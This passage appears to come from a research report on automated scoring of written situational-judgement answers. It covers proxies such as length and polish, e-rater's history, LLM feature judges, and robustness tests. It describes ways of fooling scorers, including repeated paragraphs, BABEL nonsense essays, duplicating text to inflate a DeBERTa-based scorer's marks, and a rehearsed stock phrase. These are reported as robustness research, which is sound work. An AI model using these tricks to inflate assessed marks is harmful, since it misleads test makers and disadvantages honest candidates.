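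### Can training remove the effect?

Jansen and colleagues tested a simple remedy in a second experiment, in which 66 trainee teachers marked the same four essays. Before marking, 30 of them read a sentence saying that spelling errors strongly influence teachers when they assess texts. The other 36 read a general request to be balanced and fair.

The warning almost removed the effect of spelling errors on marks for support of arguments. In the warned group, essays with many errors scored 0.07 of a point lower than those with few, compared with at least 0.6 in the other group. The warned trainees gave higher marks to badly spelt essays and lower marks to well-spelt ones than the other group did, so the warning seems to have reduced both the penalty for mistakes and the reward for clean spelling.

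It also reduced the effect on marks for vocabulary and task completion. It made no significant difference to marks for grammar or for the introduction and conclusion, and almost none to marks for the organisation of paragraphs. The trainees apparently learned to set spelling aside when judging an argument, but not when judging how well a text was organised.

Casper's raters get much more than one sentence of training, so they plausibly ignore most spelling mistakes when they judge a plan or a reason. I am less confident that they ignore coherence, which raters themselves brought up in the think-aloud sessions.

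 Jansen's results give some reason for that doubt, since organisation was where the warning failed.

Training can also wear off. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a study in which eight experienced and eight inexperienced raters learned to mark speeches with a rubric of 39 features. At first, the inexperienced raters followed the rubric more consistently than the experienced ones. Over time they paid less attention to the rubric and more to things it didn't mention, such as whether the speaker used note cards. Acuity Insights says it monitors Casper's raters, but checking whether raters agree with one another would not reveal a drift they all shared.

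A test maker could measure how much raters penalize bad writing by correcting the writing in copies of some answers and mixing them into normal marking, with the original going to one rater and the copy to another. A few hundred answers would be enough to detect even a small average difference in marks. The test maker would then know roughly how large the penalty is before training a scorer on the marks.

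## Why do automated scorers learn to reward length and polish?

A scorer can learn to reward long, polished answers even if the raters who marked its training answers never did. Developers usually look for the formula that best predicts the raters' marks. That formula gives weight to any feature that improves the prediction, including proxies, which are features that predict marks but aren't part of the construct.

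Length is an unusually good proxy for collaboration skill. A student who has thought carefully about Kendra and Alex will tend to write more than one who hasn't, because addressing both friends' worries and explaining a compromise takes space. Software can also count words almost perfectly, while any feature meant to capture collaboration will contain a lot of error because collaboration is much harder to measure.

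### How length can outweigh the competency

Suppose a developer has two features for each answer, its length and an estimate of how collaborative it is. Suppose also that the estimate correlates at 0.5 with the raters' marks, length correlates with them at 0.6, and the two features correlate with each other at 0.4.

Regression finds the pair of weights that predicts the marks best. With everything in standard deviations, the weights are:

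- competency estimate: (0.5 − 0.6 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.26 / 0.84 = 0.31
- length: (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.4²) = 0.40 / 0.84 = 0.48

The subtraction removes what each feature predicts only through its overlap with the other. Length then gets about one and a half times as much weight as the competency estimate. If an answer becomes one standard deviation longer and the estimate stays the same, the predicted mark rises by 0.48 standard deviations. The developer has done well by the usual test of agreement with raters, because the scorer's marks correlate with the raters' at 0.66 when it uses both features and at only 0.50 when it uses the competency estimate alone.

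The same three correlations would appear even if these raters cared only about competency, so they don't show that the raters like long answers. Suppose that true competency correlates at 0.87 with the marks, 0.69 with length and 0.58 with the developer's estimate, and that nothing else connects the three. Length then correlates with the marks at 0.69 × 0.87, or 0.60. The estimate correlates with the marks at 0.58 × 0.87, or 0.50, and with length at 0.58 × 0.69, or 0.40. Length gets the larger weight because it correlates more strongly with true competency than the estimate does.

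The table shows what happens if the developer improves the estimate and nothing else changes.

| Correlation of the estimate with true competency | Weight on the estimate | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 |

A larger training set would not have this effect, since it would only pin down the same weights more precisely.

Polish can gain weight in the same way. Counting misspellings is easier than judging whether a plan gives the group a real say. If good planners also tend to spell well, the count will help predict marks. If the raters also dislike mistakes, as Jansen's trainee teachers did, polish will get even more weight.

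### From Project Essay Grade to e-rater

Ellis Page, who developed Project Essay Grade, openly used measurable substitutes for the qualities he cared about. In a 1966 article, which Perelman (2020) quotes in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Page called such a quality a "trin" and its substitute a "prox". One trin was diction. Computers of the time couldn't judge whether a word was apt, but they could calculate the proportion of an essay's words that weren't on a list of common ones. Page expected students with better diction to use rarer words, so this proportion could serve as the prox.

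The testing company ETS has used its own scorer, e-rater, since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version built on a small set of features meant to be easy to interpret. Several count errors in grammar, usage, mechanics (such as punctuation) and style. Others measure how long and how rare the words are.

Two more features are called "organization" and "development". In *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024) define organization as the logarithm of the number of discourse units, which are the segments into which the software divides an essay. Development is the logarithm of the units' average length. Adding the two logarithms gives the logarithm of the essay's total length. For example, one set of essays in their study had about 12 units of 44 words each, or roughly 520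 words. A formula that rewards both features therefore rewards length, even if a developer removes word count from it.

ETS had some reason to trust these features, because they predicted human marks well. *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) summarises a study of essays for the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school. On essays that argued for a position, scores from a version of e-rater with no topic-specific features correlated at 0.79 with the first human rater's marks, compared with 0.74 for a second human rater's marks. Adding two features that compared an essay's vocabulary with that of other essays on the same topic raised e-rater's correlation only to 0.80.

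The researchers concluded that the human raters had given little weight to content, but I don't think that follows. As with the ACT essays, a formula can match marks for content without measuring content if students with good ideas also tend to write well. The two added features were also a crude test, since they compared vocabulary and not arguments.

The mistakes a scorer penalises depend partly on which ones it can detect. Perelman cites research showing that Criterion, the classroom version of e-rater, detected only about 40 per cent of article errors and 25 per cent of preposition errors. It detects non-standard verb forms much more reliably. Perelman suggests that this difference may help explain why e-rater gave Mandarin speakers higher marks than human raters did, and African Americans lower ones.

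Wendler and Bridgeman report that e-rater and human averages were almost identical for most groups, but that e-rater's average for test takers from mainland China was more than half a standard deviation higher than the human average. Research into the causes suggested that e-rater was too lenient on grammatical errors, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content. ETS researchers also suspected that coaching schools had taught students to memorise long passages that were grammatical and well structured but only loosely relevant.

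### Essays written to fool the scorer

A proxy that works on ordinary essays may fail once writers try to exploit it. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2002), in *Stumping E-Rater*, tested this by inviting people to trick the software. The 27 participants included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own specialists in writing assessment. They learned how e-rater worked, including some of the cue words it used. The researchers asked them to write two essays for each GRE question they received, one that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. Two trained human readers then marked the 63 essays on the same 1-to-6 scale as e-rater.

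Inflating a score was easier than deflating one. Of the 30 essays meant to score too high, 26 got a higher score from e-rater than from the readers. The gap was at least two points for eight of them, including three with a gap of at least three points. Only 10 of the 24 essays meant to score too low succeeded, and none by more than two points.

The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Another was to repeat a paragraph after slightly rewording its first sentence, substituting a few words and reordering the remaining sentences. Some writers also succeeded with rambling or illogical essays that used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

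In an earlier study by the same researchers, e-rater came within one point of a human rater on 93 per cent of essays by about 1,700 prospective graduate students who weren't trying to trick anyone. On the trick essays, that fell to about 65 per cent, although two human readers still agreed within one point 92 per cent of the time. The writers of the trick essays knew far more about e-rater than most students would, so the experiment shows how badly the scorer could fail but doesn't measure how often it failed in practice. In response, ETS added flags that send essays with this kind of repetition to human raters instead.

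### Nonsense with a top mark

In 2014, Les Perelman, a writing specialist at MIT, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, a program that takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical nonsense full of long, rare words. One essay began, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life."

Perelman submitted pairs of these essays to a GRE practice website that used e-rater. To make them longer, he generated two texts from the same keywords and mixed their paragraphs together. He reports scores for 38 essays. All of them got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the maximum. (One further essay got a 0 and a warning that it was too long to score accurately, according to the project's website, *BABEL Generator*.)

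Of the 16 essays with top marks, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. This fits the idea that e-rater rewards length but doesn't prove it, because the essays with lower marks may have been just as long. A better test would be to score short and long versions of the same nonsense. The results do show that an essay could get a top mark from e-rater without having any meaning.

ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, generating 106,239 BABEL essays for 100 questions from several tests. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A 2016 version with new features for coherence and grammaticality gave somewhat lower marks on three of the five writing tasks, but the researchers acknowledged that the marks were still much higher than the essays deserved.

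They also explained why e-rater didn't treat the nonsense essays as suspicious. Their scores for sophisticated vocabulary did not overlap at all with those of real essays. But e-rater's formula is linear, so it keeps adding credit as a feature's value increases, even far beyond anything a student would produce.

### What the test developers changed

The GRE's most important safeguard is a human rater. As Wendler and Bridgeman explain, one person marks each essay and e-rater provides a check. The human mark stands if the two agree. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay, and the final score comes only from human marks. ETS chose this arrangement over averaging human and e-rater marks partly because of the discrepancy for test takers from mainland China. To score well on the real test, a nonsense essay that e-rater marked highly would therefore still need a high mark from a human rater.

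Cahill and colleagues added a flag for BABEL essays. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on e-rater's own features, and it correctly separated all 41,260 nonsense and genuine essays in a test set. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests to see whether it would wrongly flag students. It flagged 90, nearly all of which human raters had given the lowest mark or judged impossible to score. (The paper's abstract says 76, but that is the figure for only one of the five tasks.)

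Perelman replied that the flag solved a problem that didn't exist, since nobody can run the BABEL Generator during an exam. He worried instead about students who learn its methods by memorising rare words and padding their sentences. The evidence on rare words is mixed. In a 2014 study that Cahill and colleagues describe, Bejar and others replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objected that this meant changing only ten words in a 200-word essay. The study suggests that memorising a few rare words would help a student little, but it didn't test the effect of also writing a much longer essay.

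I find Perelman's broader point convincing. Flags catch essays that look abnormal, but they don't change the weights in the scoring formula. An essay written in clean prose but 50 per cent longer than its ideas require doesn't look abnormal, so it will get too high a mark.

### Newer scorers and newer writers

Many newer scorers use a language model instead of a list of features. Developers take a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and fine-tune it, which means adjusting it until its outputs match human marks on a set of essays. The model can learn to use length, or anything else in the text that predicts marks, even if nobody tells it to count words.

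In October 2025, Ravindran and Choi tested a scorer of this kind, based on a language model called DeBERTa. When they duplicated the text of an essay, its score rose by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 1 to 6, even though the copy added no ideas. Much the same method had worked on e-rater more than two decades earlier. The result doesn't show exactly what the model was responding to, because duplication doubles both the essay's length and every phrase that the model may associate with good essays. Not every modern scorer has this fault. Walsh and Ivan found that duplicating answers slightly lowered the scores from their LLM-based SJT scorer.

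Essays written by AI provide a different test because they can combine excellent language with weak reasoning. Zhong and colleagues had ten LLMs from 2023 and 2024 write 200 essays each in response to two GRE questions. They asked for about 500 words, the typical length of a GRE essay. E-rater and professional GRE raters, who didn't know that any of the essays came from AI, marked them from 0 to 6. E-rater gave all ten models higher average marks than the human raters did. The table shows four of the models.

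| Model | Human average | e-rater average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 (13B) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

The gap between human and e-rater scores was largest for the oldest Llama model. Human raters gave 78 per cent of its essays a 2 or lower, while e-rater gave 78.5 per cent of them a 4 or higher. The top two models also switched places, with Gemini ranked first by human raters and GPT-4o ranked first by e-rater.

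Extra length probably doesn't explain most of these differences, since the 2024 models' essays stayed fairly close to 500 words. Zhong and colleagues attribute the differences to the essays' almost flawless language but shallow content. Later LLMs may argue better, so the gaps could be smaller for essays they write today.

Jiangang Hao, a director of research at ETS who took part in the study, explains in *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) that e-rater learned from essays by people, among whom accurate grammar and clear organisation often go with strong reasoning. AI has weakened that connection, so the old weights now inflate scores. Hao says the findings don't mean that e-rater is flawed, but recommends that future scorers put more emphasis on reasoning and evidence.

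This explanation is plausible, but it implies that e-rater had been using the quality of the language as a proxy for the quality of the reasoning. The proxy was sometimes wrong before AI too, for instance when a student wrote well and reasoned badly. Such students were too uncommon to have much effect on the overall agreement with human raters.

### Why the problem is worse in a situational judgement test

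In an essay test, the proxies at least overlap with the construct. Perelman discusses ETS researcher Paul Deane's argument that e-rater measures vocabulary, accuracy and fluency, which writers need to master so that they can concentrate on their argument and audience. On this view, a scorer that gives grammar too much weight still measures part of writing ability. Its main fault is that it leaves out too much of the rest, which Messick called construct underrepresentation.

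That defence does not apply to an SJT of collaboration, where any credit for grammar or vocabulary is construct-irrelevant variance. A general essay scorer would probably give a good mark to the student who tells Kendra, in flawless prose, to impose her schedule. Retraining the scorer on SJT marks would help, but the regression example shows that it could still give length more weight than collaboration.

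Short answers may make this worse. The 545 SJT answers in Walsh and Ivan's experiments averaged 54 words, compared with about 500 in a typical GRE essay. An answer that short gives a scorer less evidence of collaboration, so its estimate is likely to be noisier, and the scorer gives more weight to length as the estimate gets noisier. The 200-word limit also leaves plenty of room for padding.

A proxy such as length can make scores more accurate, which a developer could give as a reason to use it. In the regression example, adding length raises the scorer's correlation with true competency from 0.58 to 0.77. But the remaining errors now consistently favour people who write a lot over people who are concise, type slowly or are working in a second language. Averaging over 30 questions reduces random errors but not this bias, because a person who writes briefly will probably do so on all 30.

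## How can a scorer be built around the competency itself?

A regression can only weight the features it is given, so a developer who doesn't want a collaboration scorer to reward length or spelling can leave both out and supply only features of collaboration. Those features are hard to measure. Until recently, very little software could tell whether an answer takes both Kendra's and Alex's worries seriously.

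### Where writing quality can get in

Most current scorers follow one of three designs. A model trained end to end learns to predict raters' marks from the whole text of an answer, as the DeBERTa essay scorer did. An LLM grader marks an answer using the question and a rubric, without training on raters' marks. A feature-based scorer measures named features and combines them with a formula. E-rater's features were mostly counts and averages, but in some newer scorers an LLM judges whether an answer shows each feature.

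| Design | What determines the mark | How writing quality can get in |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained end to end | Any pattern in the text that predicted raters' marks | Raters' dislike of bad writing, or wording that happens to go with high marks |
| LLM grader | The rubric and the LLM's response to the text | Preferences from the LLM's general training, or loose wording in the rubric |
| LLM-judged features plus regression | The judged features and their weights | Features that depend on prose, or judges that react to it |

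*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026) compares designs like these for Ofqual, England's exams regulator. With a conventional feature-based scorer, the designers control whether marks depend on construct-relevant features. With the other two designs, this is unknown until someone investigates it. LLM graders that never train on raters' marks can't pick up biases from them, but they may still have biases from their other training data and may not give the same answer the same mark every time.

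When an LLM judges the features, the designers have only part of the control that Williamson describes. They choose which features count, but not how the LLM decides whether an answer shows one. They still have to investigate each judge, although its judgments on "Does this answer consider Alex's point of view?" are easier to check than its judgments on "How good is this answer?"

Williamson notes that designers also have to decide whether to include writing features that serve as proxies, such as length. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), which concerns students' critical reasoning about online information, gives the LLM nine readability measures along with other statistics about the text. One of them is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which rises with sentence and word length. This number may affect the LLM's mark even if the rubric is only about reasoning.

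### Scoring content before LLMs

Developers of scorers for short factual answers faced a simpler version of the problem years ago. If a science question asks what information is missing from an experiment's description, a scorer should accept "vineager" as vinegar. In *The Influence of Spelling Errors on Content Scoring Performance*, Horbach, Ding and Zesch (2017) studied a public collection of about 2,200 answers to each of ten such questions. For each question, they trained a classifier to predict the marks from short sequences of words and letters.

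About 3 per cent of the words were misspelt. Answers with a higher share of misspellings did not get significantly lower marks, which suggests that the human markers ignored spelling. Correcting the spelling made almost no difference to the classifier, whose weighted kappa with the human marks was 0.68 both before and after hand-checked corrections.

The letter sequences made the classifier more robust to spelling mistakes. A program that compares whole words treats "expirment" and "experiment" as unrelated, but the two share sequences such as "exp" and "men". When Horbach and colleagues added many artificial mistakes, agreement dropped substantially for classifiers that used only words, and much less for those that also used letter sequences.

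Common misspellings can also become features. Students wrote "streched" 117 times in answers to one question, which is often enough for a classifier to learn which marks tend to go with it. If weaker students made this mistake more often, the classifier could give lower marks to answers that contain it.

The unchanged kappa doesn't rule this out, because some marks could have gone up and others down after the corrections while overall agreement stayed the same. Comparing each answer's mark before and after correction would show whether spelling had lowered it.

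Word sequences suit questions with a limited number of right answers, but Kendra and Alex could involve their group in many good ways. In *Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Situational Judgment Tests*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2023) dealt with this variety by scoring behaviours. They gave 627 schoolteachers in Shenzhen 20 scenarios about problems such as managing students or communicating with parents, and asked what they would do. Coders sorted the answers of 300 teachers, sentence by sentence, into typical behaviours, usually about a dozen per scenario. Two raters then agreed on how many points each behaviour deserved, from 0 to 3. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise the behaviours in new sentences and predict their points.

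As in the first experiment by Lievens and colleagues, a clumsy sentence about calling a student's parents should score as high as an elegant one.

For 94 teachers whose answers were not in the training data, the automated total scores correlated at 0.95 with the human scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.82. Correlations for single scenarios ranged from 0.48 to 0.90. Working sentence by sentence was important, because networks designed to list all the behaviours in a whole answer were only 46 to 55 per cent accurate in a trial on one scenario. The final network identified the behaviour in 58 to 81 per cent of sentences, depending on the scenario.

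Even so, this scorer could reward people for how they write. It added up the points for all the behaviours in an answer, so a teacher who listed three actions worth 2, 2 and 1 would outscore one who described a single excellent action worth 3. It also used punctuation to split answers into sentences, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that non-standard punctuation made the splitting less accurate. A teacher who ran two good actions together in one sentence might get points for only one of them. Xu and colleagues did not test how much either problem affected scores.

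### Seven features and five LLMs

A developer using an LLM can describe a feature in words instead of labelling thousands of sentences. Walsh and colleagues tried this on Casper in 2025. They started with the nine construct-relevant factors from Iqbal's study of what influences Casper's raters, then dropped two that would have required different instructions for each scenario.

Two researchers classified 162 typed responses on the seven remaining features. The responses came from six scenarios, with equal numbers at every mark. Four features were true or false. The others had three or four levels. For example, a justification could be absent, superficial, reasonable, or clear and compelling.

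Five LLMs then did the same task. Each prompt contained the scenario (or a summary, if it was a video), the questions, the response, and a description of one feature and its possible levels. The LLM had to choose a level and give a reason. The prompts included no example responses (zero-shot prompting). Walsh and colleagues asked about one feature at a time because earlier research on essay scoring had found that LLMs did better this way. Separate prompts may also reduce the halo effect.

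The researchers averaged each LLM's kappas with the two humans. They then gave one LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, longer prompts that explained what each level meant.

| Feature | Two humans | Best LLM, short prompt | o4-mini, short prompt | o4-mini, levels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifies the course of action | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Considers different people's perspectives | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
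| Grasps the social and emotional dynamics | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Dismisses someone's legitimate concerns | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Says that information is lacking | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Offers insightful, novel or creative arguments | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Is vague or unclear | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.19 |

With the short prompts, the LLMs matched the humans only in judging whether a response said that information was lacking. A keyword search might do nearly as well on this feature. The phrase "gather more information" appeared in seven responses, and GPT-4o mini, the best LLM on this feature, flagged six of them. One human flagged all seven and the other flagged four.

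On the other features, o4-mini often used different thresholds between levels from the humans. It labelled 22 per cent of responses as dismissive, compared with 5 to 6 per cent for the humans, and 43 per cent as vague, compared with 21 and 12 per cent. It labelled only one of the 162 responses as containing creative arguments, while the humans labelled 27 and 33.

A misplaced threshold can lower kappa a great deal by itself. If o4-mini had flagged every response that either human considered dismissive, and its only fault was to flag too many others, its average kappa would still have been only about 0.34. Its actual kappa was 0.17, so it must also have missed some responses that the humans flagged. The longer prompt, which explained the levels, raised its kappa to 0.38. That is above 0.34, so the prompt must have changed how many responses o4-mini flagged.

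The threshold explains much less for vagueness. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 0.41, but o4-mini reached only 0.11. It was little better than chance at identifying the responses that the humans found vague, and explaining the levels hardly helped.

Each human labelled only eight or ten responses as dismissive, so a few different decisions would noticeably change these kappas. The improvement from the longer prompts would probably be smaller on new responses, because Walsh and colleagues wrote those prompts after seeing o4-mini's errors and tested them on the same 162 responses. However, all five LLMs are now outdated, and newer ones may well do better.

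### From features to marks

The 2025 study classified responses but did not score them. Acuity Insights later built a complete scorer for the Professional Skills Development test, the 30-question SJT that includes the scenario about Kendra and Alex. Unlike Casper, this test is mainly meant to give students feedback during their studies.

The company needed two sets of human judgements. To develop the 44 LLM judges, it had human raters assess 100 answers to each question for the features relevant to that question. Developers repeatedly revised the prompts, this time including example answers, and compared the results with the human assessments. Acuity Insights reports an average weighted kappa of 0.548 between judges and humans, almost the same as the 0.550 between two humans. The 0.548 may be slightly too high, because the company describes holding back answers to test the regressions but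 not to test the judges.

Raters marked the 26,571 answers from 1 to 5 to provide training data for the regressions. The answers came from 910 students at six schools, with programmes in business, engineering, health sciences and medicine. Each question has its own regression, so fewer than 900 answers were available to fit each one. That is a reasonable number for estimating three to eight weights, though it would be small for training a language model end to end.

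Walsh and Ivan explain that questions about different competencies share no features. Questions about the same competency use the same features but can weight them differently. This makes it harder for a general quality, such as fluency, to raise a student's marks on every question. Fluency could still do so if most of the 44 judges were slightly biased toward fluent answers.

The design also partly protects against raters' biases. Suppose the raters penalised bad spelling but every LLM judge ignored it. Correcting the spelling in an answer would then leave the regression's inputs unchanged, so it could not change the mark. A model trained end to end on the same marks could learn the penalty directly.

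The biases could still distort the weights. If students who spell well also tend to justify their plans more fully, the regression would attribute part of the reward for good spelling to justification and give justification too much weight. Two students with equally good justifications would still get equal credit for them, but the score would reflect a slightly different mix of skills from the one the test maker intended.

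*Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) describes a similar scorer for counselling conversations. An LLM reads the whole transcript and rates named qualities from 1 to 5, and a regression uses these ratings to predict experts' scores. The scorer's four judges produce 26 ratings between them, so each judge rates several qualities, whereas Acuity Insights uses a separate judge for each feature.

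### Can a judge separate the idea from the prose?

Giving a feature a construct-relevant name doesn't ensure that an LLM will judge it independently of style. The feature "Vague or unclear" covers both empty plans and tangled sentences, as the earlier discussion of Casper showed. "Insightful, novel, or creative arguments" is similar, because an ordinary idea can seem insightful when the wording is striking.

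Walsh and colleagues print a polished response to the scenario about Gary, the manager who takes credit for his team's work. The respondent writes that when supervisors vanish, "teammates can feel adrift". O4-mini gave the response the highest level for considering different perspectives, and its reasons were all about content, such as the writer's offer to hear about the pressures Gary is under. Those are good reasons, but they don't show that the same ideas in broken English would have reached the same level. An LLM's explanation, like a human rater's, may leave out something that influenced the decision.

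A judge can have a moderate kappa even with a large influence of this kind. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 answers all consider both Kendra's and Alex's worries, and that half are fluent and half are clumsy. One judge misses the feature in 10 fluent answers and 10 clumsy ones. Another misses it in 2 fluent answers and 18 clumsy ones. If the judges do equally well on all other answers, they will have the same kappa with a perfect human rater. But if the regression gives one point for the feature, the second judge's errors lower clumsy writers' scores by an average of 0.36 points and fluent writers' scores by 0.04, although their ideas are equally good. A judge with a kappa of 0.95 would make few errors that could fall this unevenly, but one with a kappa of 0.55 makes many.

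The judges for the 30-question test agree with humans as well as humans agree with each other, but that offers little reassurance if the human ratings themselves depend on writing quality. The trainee teachers in Jansen's experiments gave lower marks for support of arguments when an essay contained more spelling mistakes. If the raters who assessed features for Acuity Insights did something similar, developers who revised the prompts to match their ratings may have brought the same bias into the judges. Example answers could also introduce the bias, because an LLM given only badly written examples of vague answers may treat bad writing as a sign of vagueness.

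Human raters may find it easier to agree on a whole answer than on its features. Iqbal, Ivan and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier, human-rated version of the test with 13 scenarios. Two raters' marks for the same answer correlated at 0.79 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.91 across 35 questions. A correlation isn't directly comparable with a kappa of 0.55, and a mark from 1 to 9 can capture finer differences than a few levels. Still, the gap suggests that breaking a mark into features makes it easier to interpret but doesn't make each judgement more reliable.

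Acuity Insights tells its software to ignore spelling, grammar and formatting when it writes feedback for students. That rule only affects what the feedback mentions, so it can't correct a judge's earlier decision if that decision was influenced by spelling.

Developers can reduce the problem by defining features more narrowly. For example, a prompt could have the scorer check whether an answer specifies who will do what and when, rather than whether it is vague. The invented answer in broken English would pass because in it Kendra brings a first draft, everyone chooses a part and the meeting lasts 20 minutes. "They should communicate better" would fail despite its correct grammar. The prompt could also include a clumsily written example at the highest level and a polished one at the lowest, so that prose quality doesn't predict the correct score.

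However, a narrow definition, such as a checklist of specific actions, may miss a good answer that nobody anticipated, which is the construct underrepresentation that Messick warned about. Features such as creativity exist partly to catch those answers, but it may be impossible to define these features in a way that fully separates an idea from its expression. For these features in particular, developers should rewrite answers in plainer or clumsier English and check whether the judge's decision changes.

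## What happens to an SJT scorer's marks when only the writing changes?

Acuity Insights built its scorer for the Professional Skills Development test from narrow LLM judgements, partly to keep writing quality from affecting the marks. In March 2026, Walsh and Ivan tested whether this worked. They changed the text of real answers in 20 ways and rescored each version. In two further tests, they paired unchanged answers with the wrong question.

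If the average mark changes, the scorer may be responding to something other than the ideas in an answer, or the edit may have altered those ideas.

Walsh and Ivan ran simulations and found that they needed at least 500 answers to estimate Cohen's d with a 95 per cent confidence interval less than 0.2 wide. They then split the scale from 1 to 5 into ten equal bands and, for each of the 30 questions, randomly chose up to two answers from each band. The scorer had never used some bands on some questions, so they got 545 answers, from 318 students, rather than the full 600. Each band contributed between 42 and 60 answers. The original answers had an average score of 3.11.

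### Adding words without adding ideas

In the first experiment, Walsh and Ivan added text to the end of every answer.

| Text added | Average length in words | Average mark | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 3.11 | |
| A second copy of the answer | 107.4 | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the competency | 61.6 | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A restatement of the scenario | 95.7 | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A rehearsed phrase | 66.0 | 3.28 | 0.16 |

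Restating the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer but left the average mark almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the scorer doesn't reward length alone, as a formula with a large weight on word count would. Walsh and Ivan didn't test another kind of padding, in which a student stretches one reason over three sentences. An LLM judge might score that as a fuller justification.

The sentence naming the competency, such as "This question is designed to assess collaboration," made no difference either, so a student can't raise a mark just by mentioning the right word.

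Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average mark by 0.29 points. Walsh and Ivan present this as a strength, because the same trick raised marks from older scorers, and they suggest that the repetition made answers less clear. The lower mark does remove a temptation to cheat. But a second copy doesn't change the ideas in an answer, so a scorer that looked only at ideas would have given the same mark. The drop shows that presentation can affect this scorer. Few students will paste an answer in twice, but many repeat themselves when they are short of time, and it would be useful to know whether that lowers their marks.

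The rehearsed phrase was "I would approach the situation in a respectful, non-confrontational, and non-judgmental manner." Adding it raised the average mark by 0.17 points, which Walsh and Ivan describe as a very small effect, but the effect may have been larger for weak answers. The standard deviation of the marks fell from 1.17 to 1.02, as happens when weak answers gain more than strong ones. The other three kinds of padding left it between 1.12 and 1.15. If the phrase moved the marks closer together without changing their order, an answer that originally got 1.5 would have gained about 0.4 points, and one that got 4.7 would have gained nothing.

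Some credit for the phrase is defensible, since treating people with respect is relevant to most of these scenarios. But a student can memorise the sentence and attach it to almost any answer, including one that shows no understanding of the people involved. Walsh and Ivan acknowledge this and recommend testing more phrases, alone and in combination.

### Garbling the spelling

For the spelling test, a program altered each character in every answer with a fixed probability, set from 5 to 50 per cent in steps of five points. Of these edits, 40 per cent replaced a character, 30 per cent deleted one and 30 per cent inserted one. The program chose the new letters at random from the alphabet, in upper and lower case.

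Even the mildest setting, which gives each character a 5 per cent chance of changing, introduces more errors than most students would. A five-letter word has a 77 per cent chance of staying intact (0.95^5), so nearly a quarter of such words will contain an error, compared with about 3 per cent of words in the real science answers that Horbach and colleagues studied. At 30 per cent, five out of six five-letter words contain an error. Walsh and Ivan illustrate this by garbling a sentence about their own results: "These esflts indicape that ofur ecsrind sytv ails rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs."

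| Characters altered | Average mark | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.11 | |
| 5% | 3.06 | −0.04 |
| 10% | 3.21 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 30% | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| 35% | 2.80 | −0.25 |
| 40% | 2.24 | −0.70 |
| 50% | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Marks hardly changed until the text was close to unreadable, and then they collapsed. The collapse is reasonable, because nobody can give credit for an idea they can't read. The earlier stability rules out any sizeable penalty for the number of misspelt words, since such a penalty would have lowered marks at 5 per cent.

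At the 10 per cent error rate, the average mark rose by 0.10 points, even though random typing errors can't improve a plan for Kendra and Alex. The confidence interval for d (0.01 to 0.18) just excludes zero, but with ten error rates to compare, one result like this could easily be chance. Alternatively, the scorer's marks may vary slightly from one run to the next. Walsh and Ivan could have checked this by scoring the unaltered answers a second time, but they don't report doing so. Without that check, a change of 0.1 in any single set of answers is hard to interpret.

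Walsh and Ivan call random edits a worst case, because the mistakes people make are more predictable and so easier for an LLM to decode. That is a good argument about legibility but a weaker one about bias. A stray capital V in the middle of "spelling" looks like a corrupted file, whereas "evrybody say what part he want" looks like the work of someone with limited English. LLMs are trained on a lot of text containing mistakes of the second kind, and may have learned to associate them with weaker answers. Random letters wouldn't trigger that association, so a scorer could pass a test that uses random edits and still mark down answers with real misspellings.

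A more realistic version would insert mistakes that students actually make, including grammatical ones. The program scrambled letters but never deliberately dropped an article, changed a verb ending or put words in the wrong order, and those mistakes appear throughout the invented answer in broken English.

### Making the prose simpler or more elaborate

Walsh and Ivan then had an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, rephrase every answer at a higher or lower reading level while keeping its meaning. They measured the result with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

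grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The formula comes from the US Navy, which was worried that its recruits couldn't follow their training manuals. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, gave 531 enlisted personnel a reading test and then passages from the manuals with every fifth word missing. They assigned each of the 18 passages to the grade at which half the readers could fill in at least 35 per cent of the gaps. They then used regression to find the weights that best predicted those grades from sentence length and syllables.

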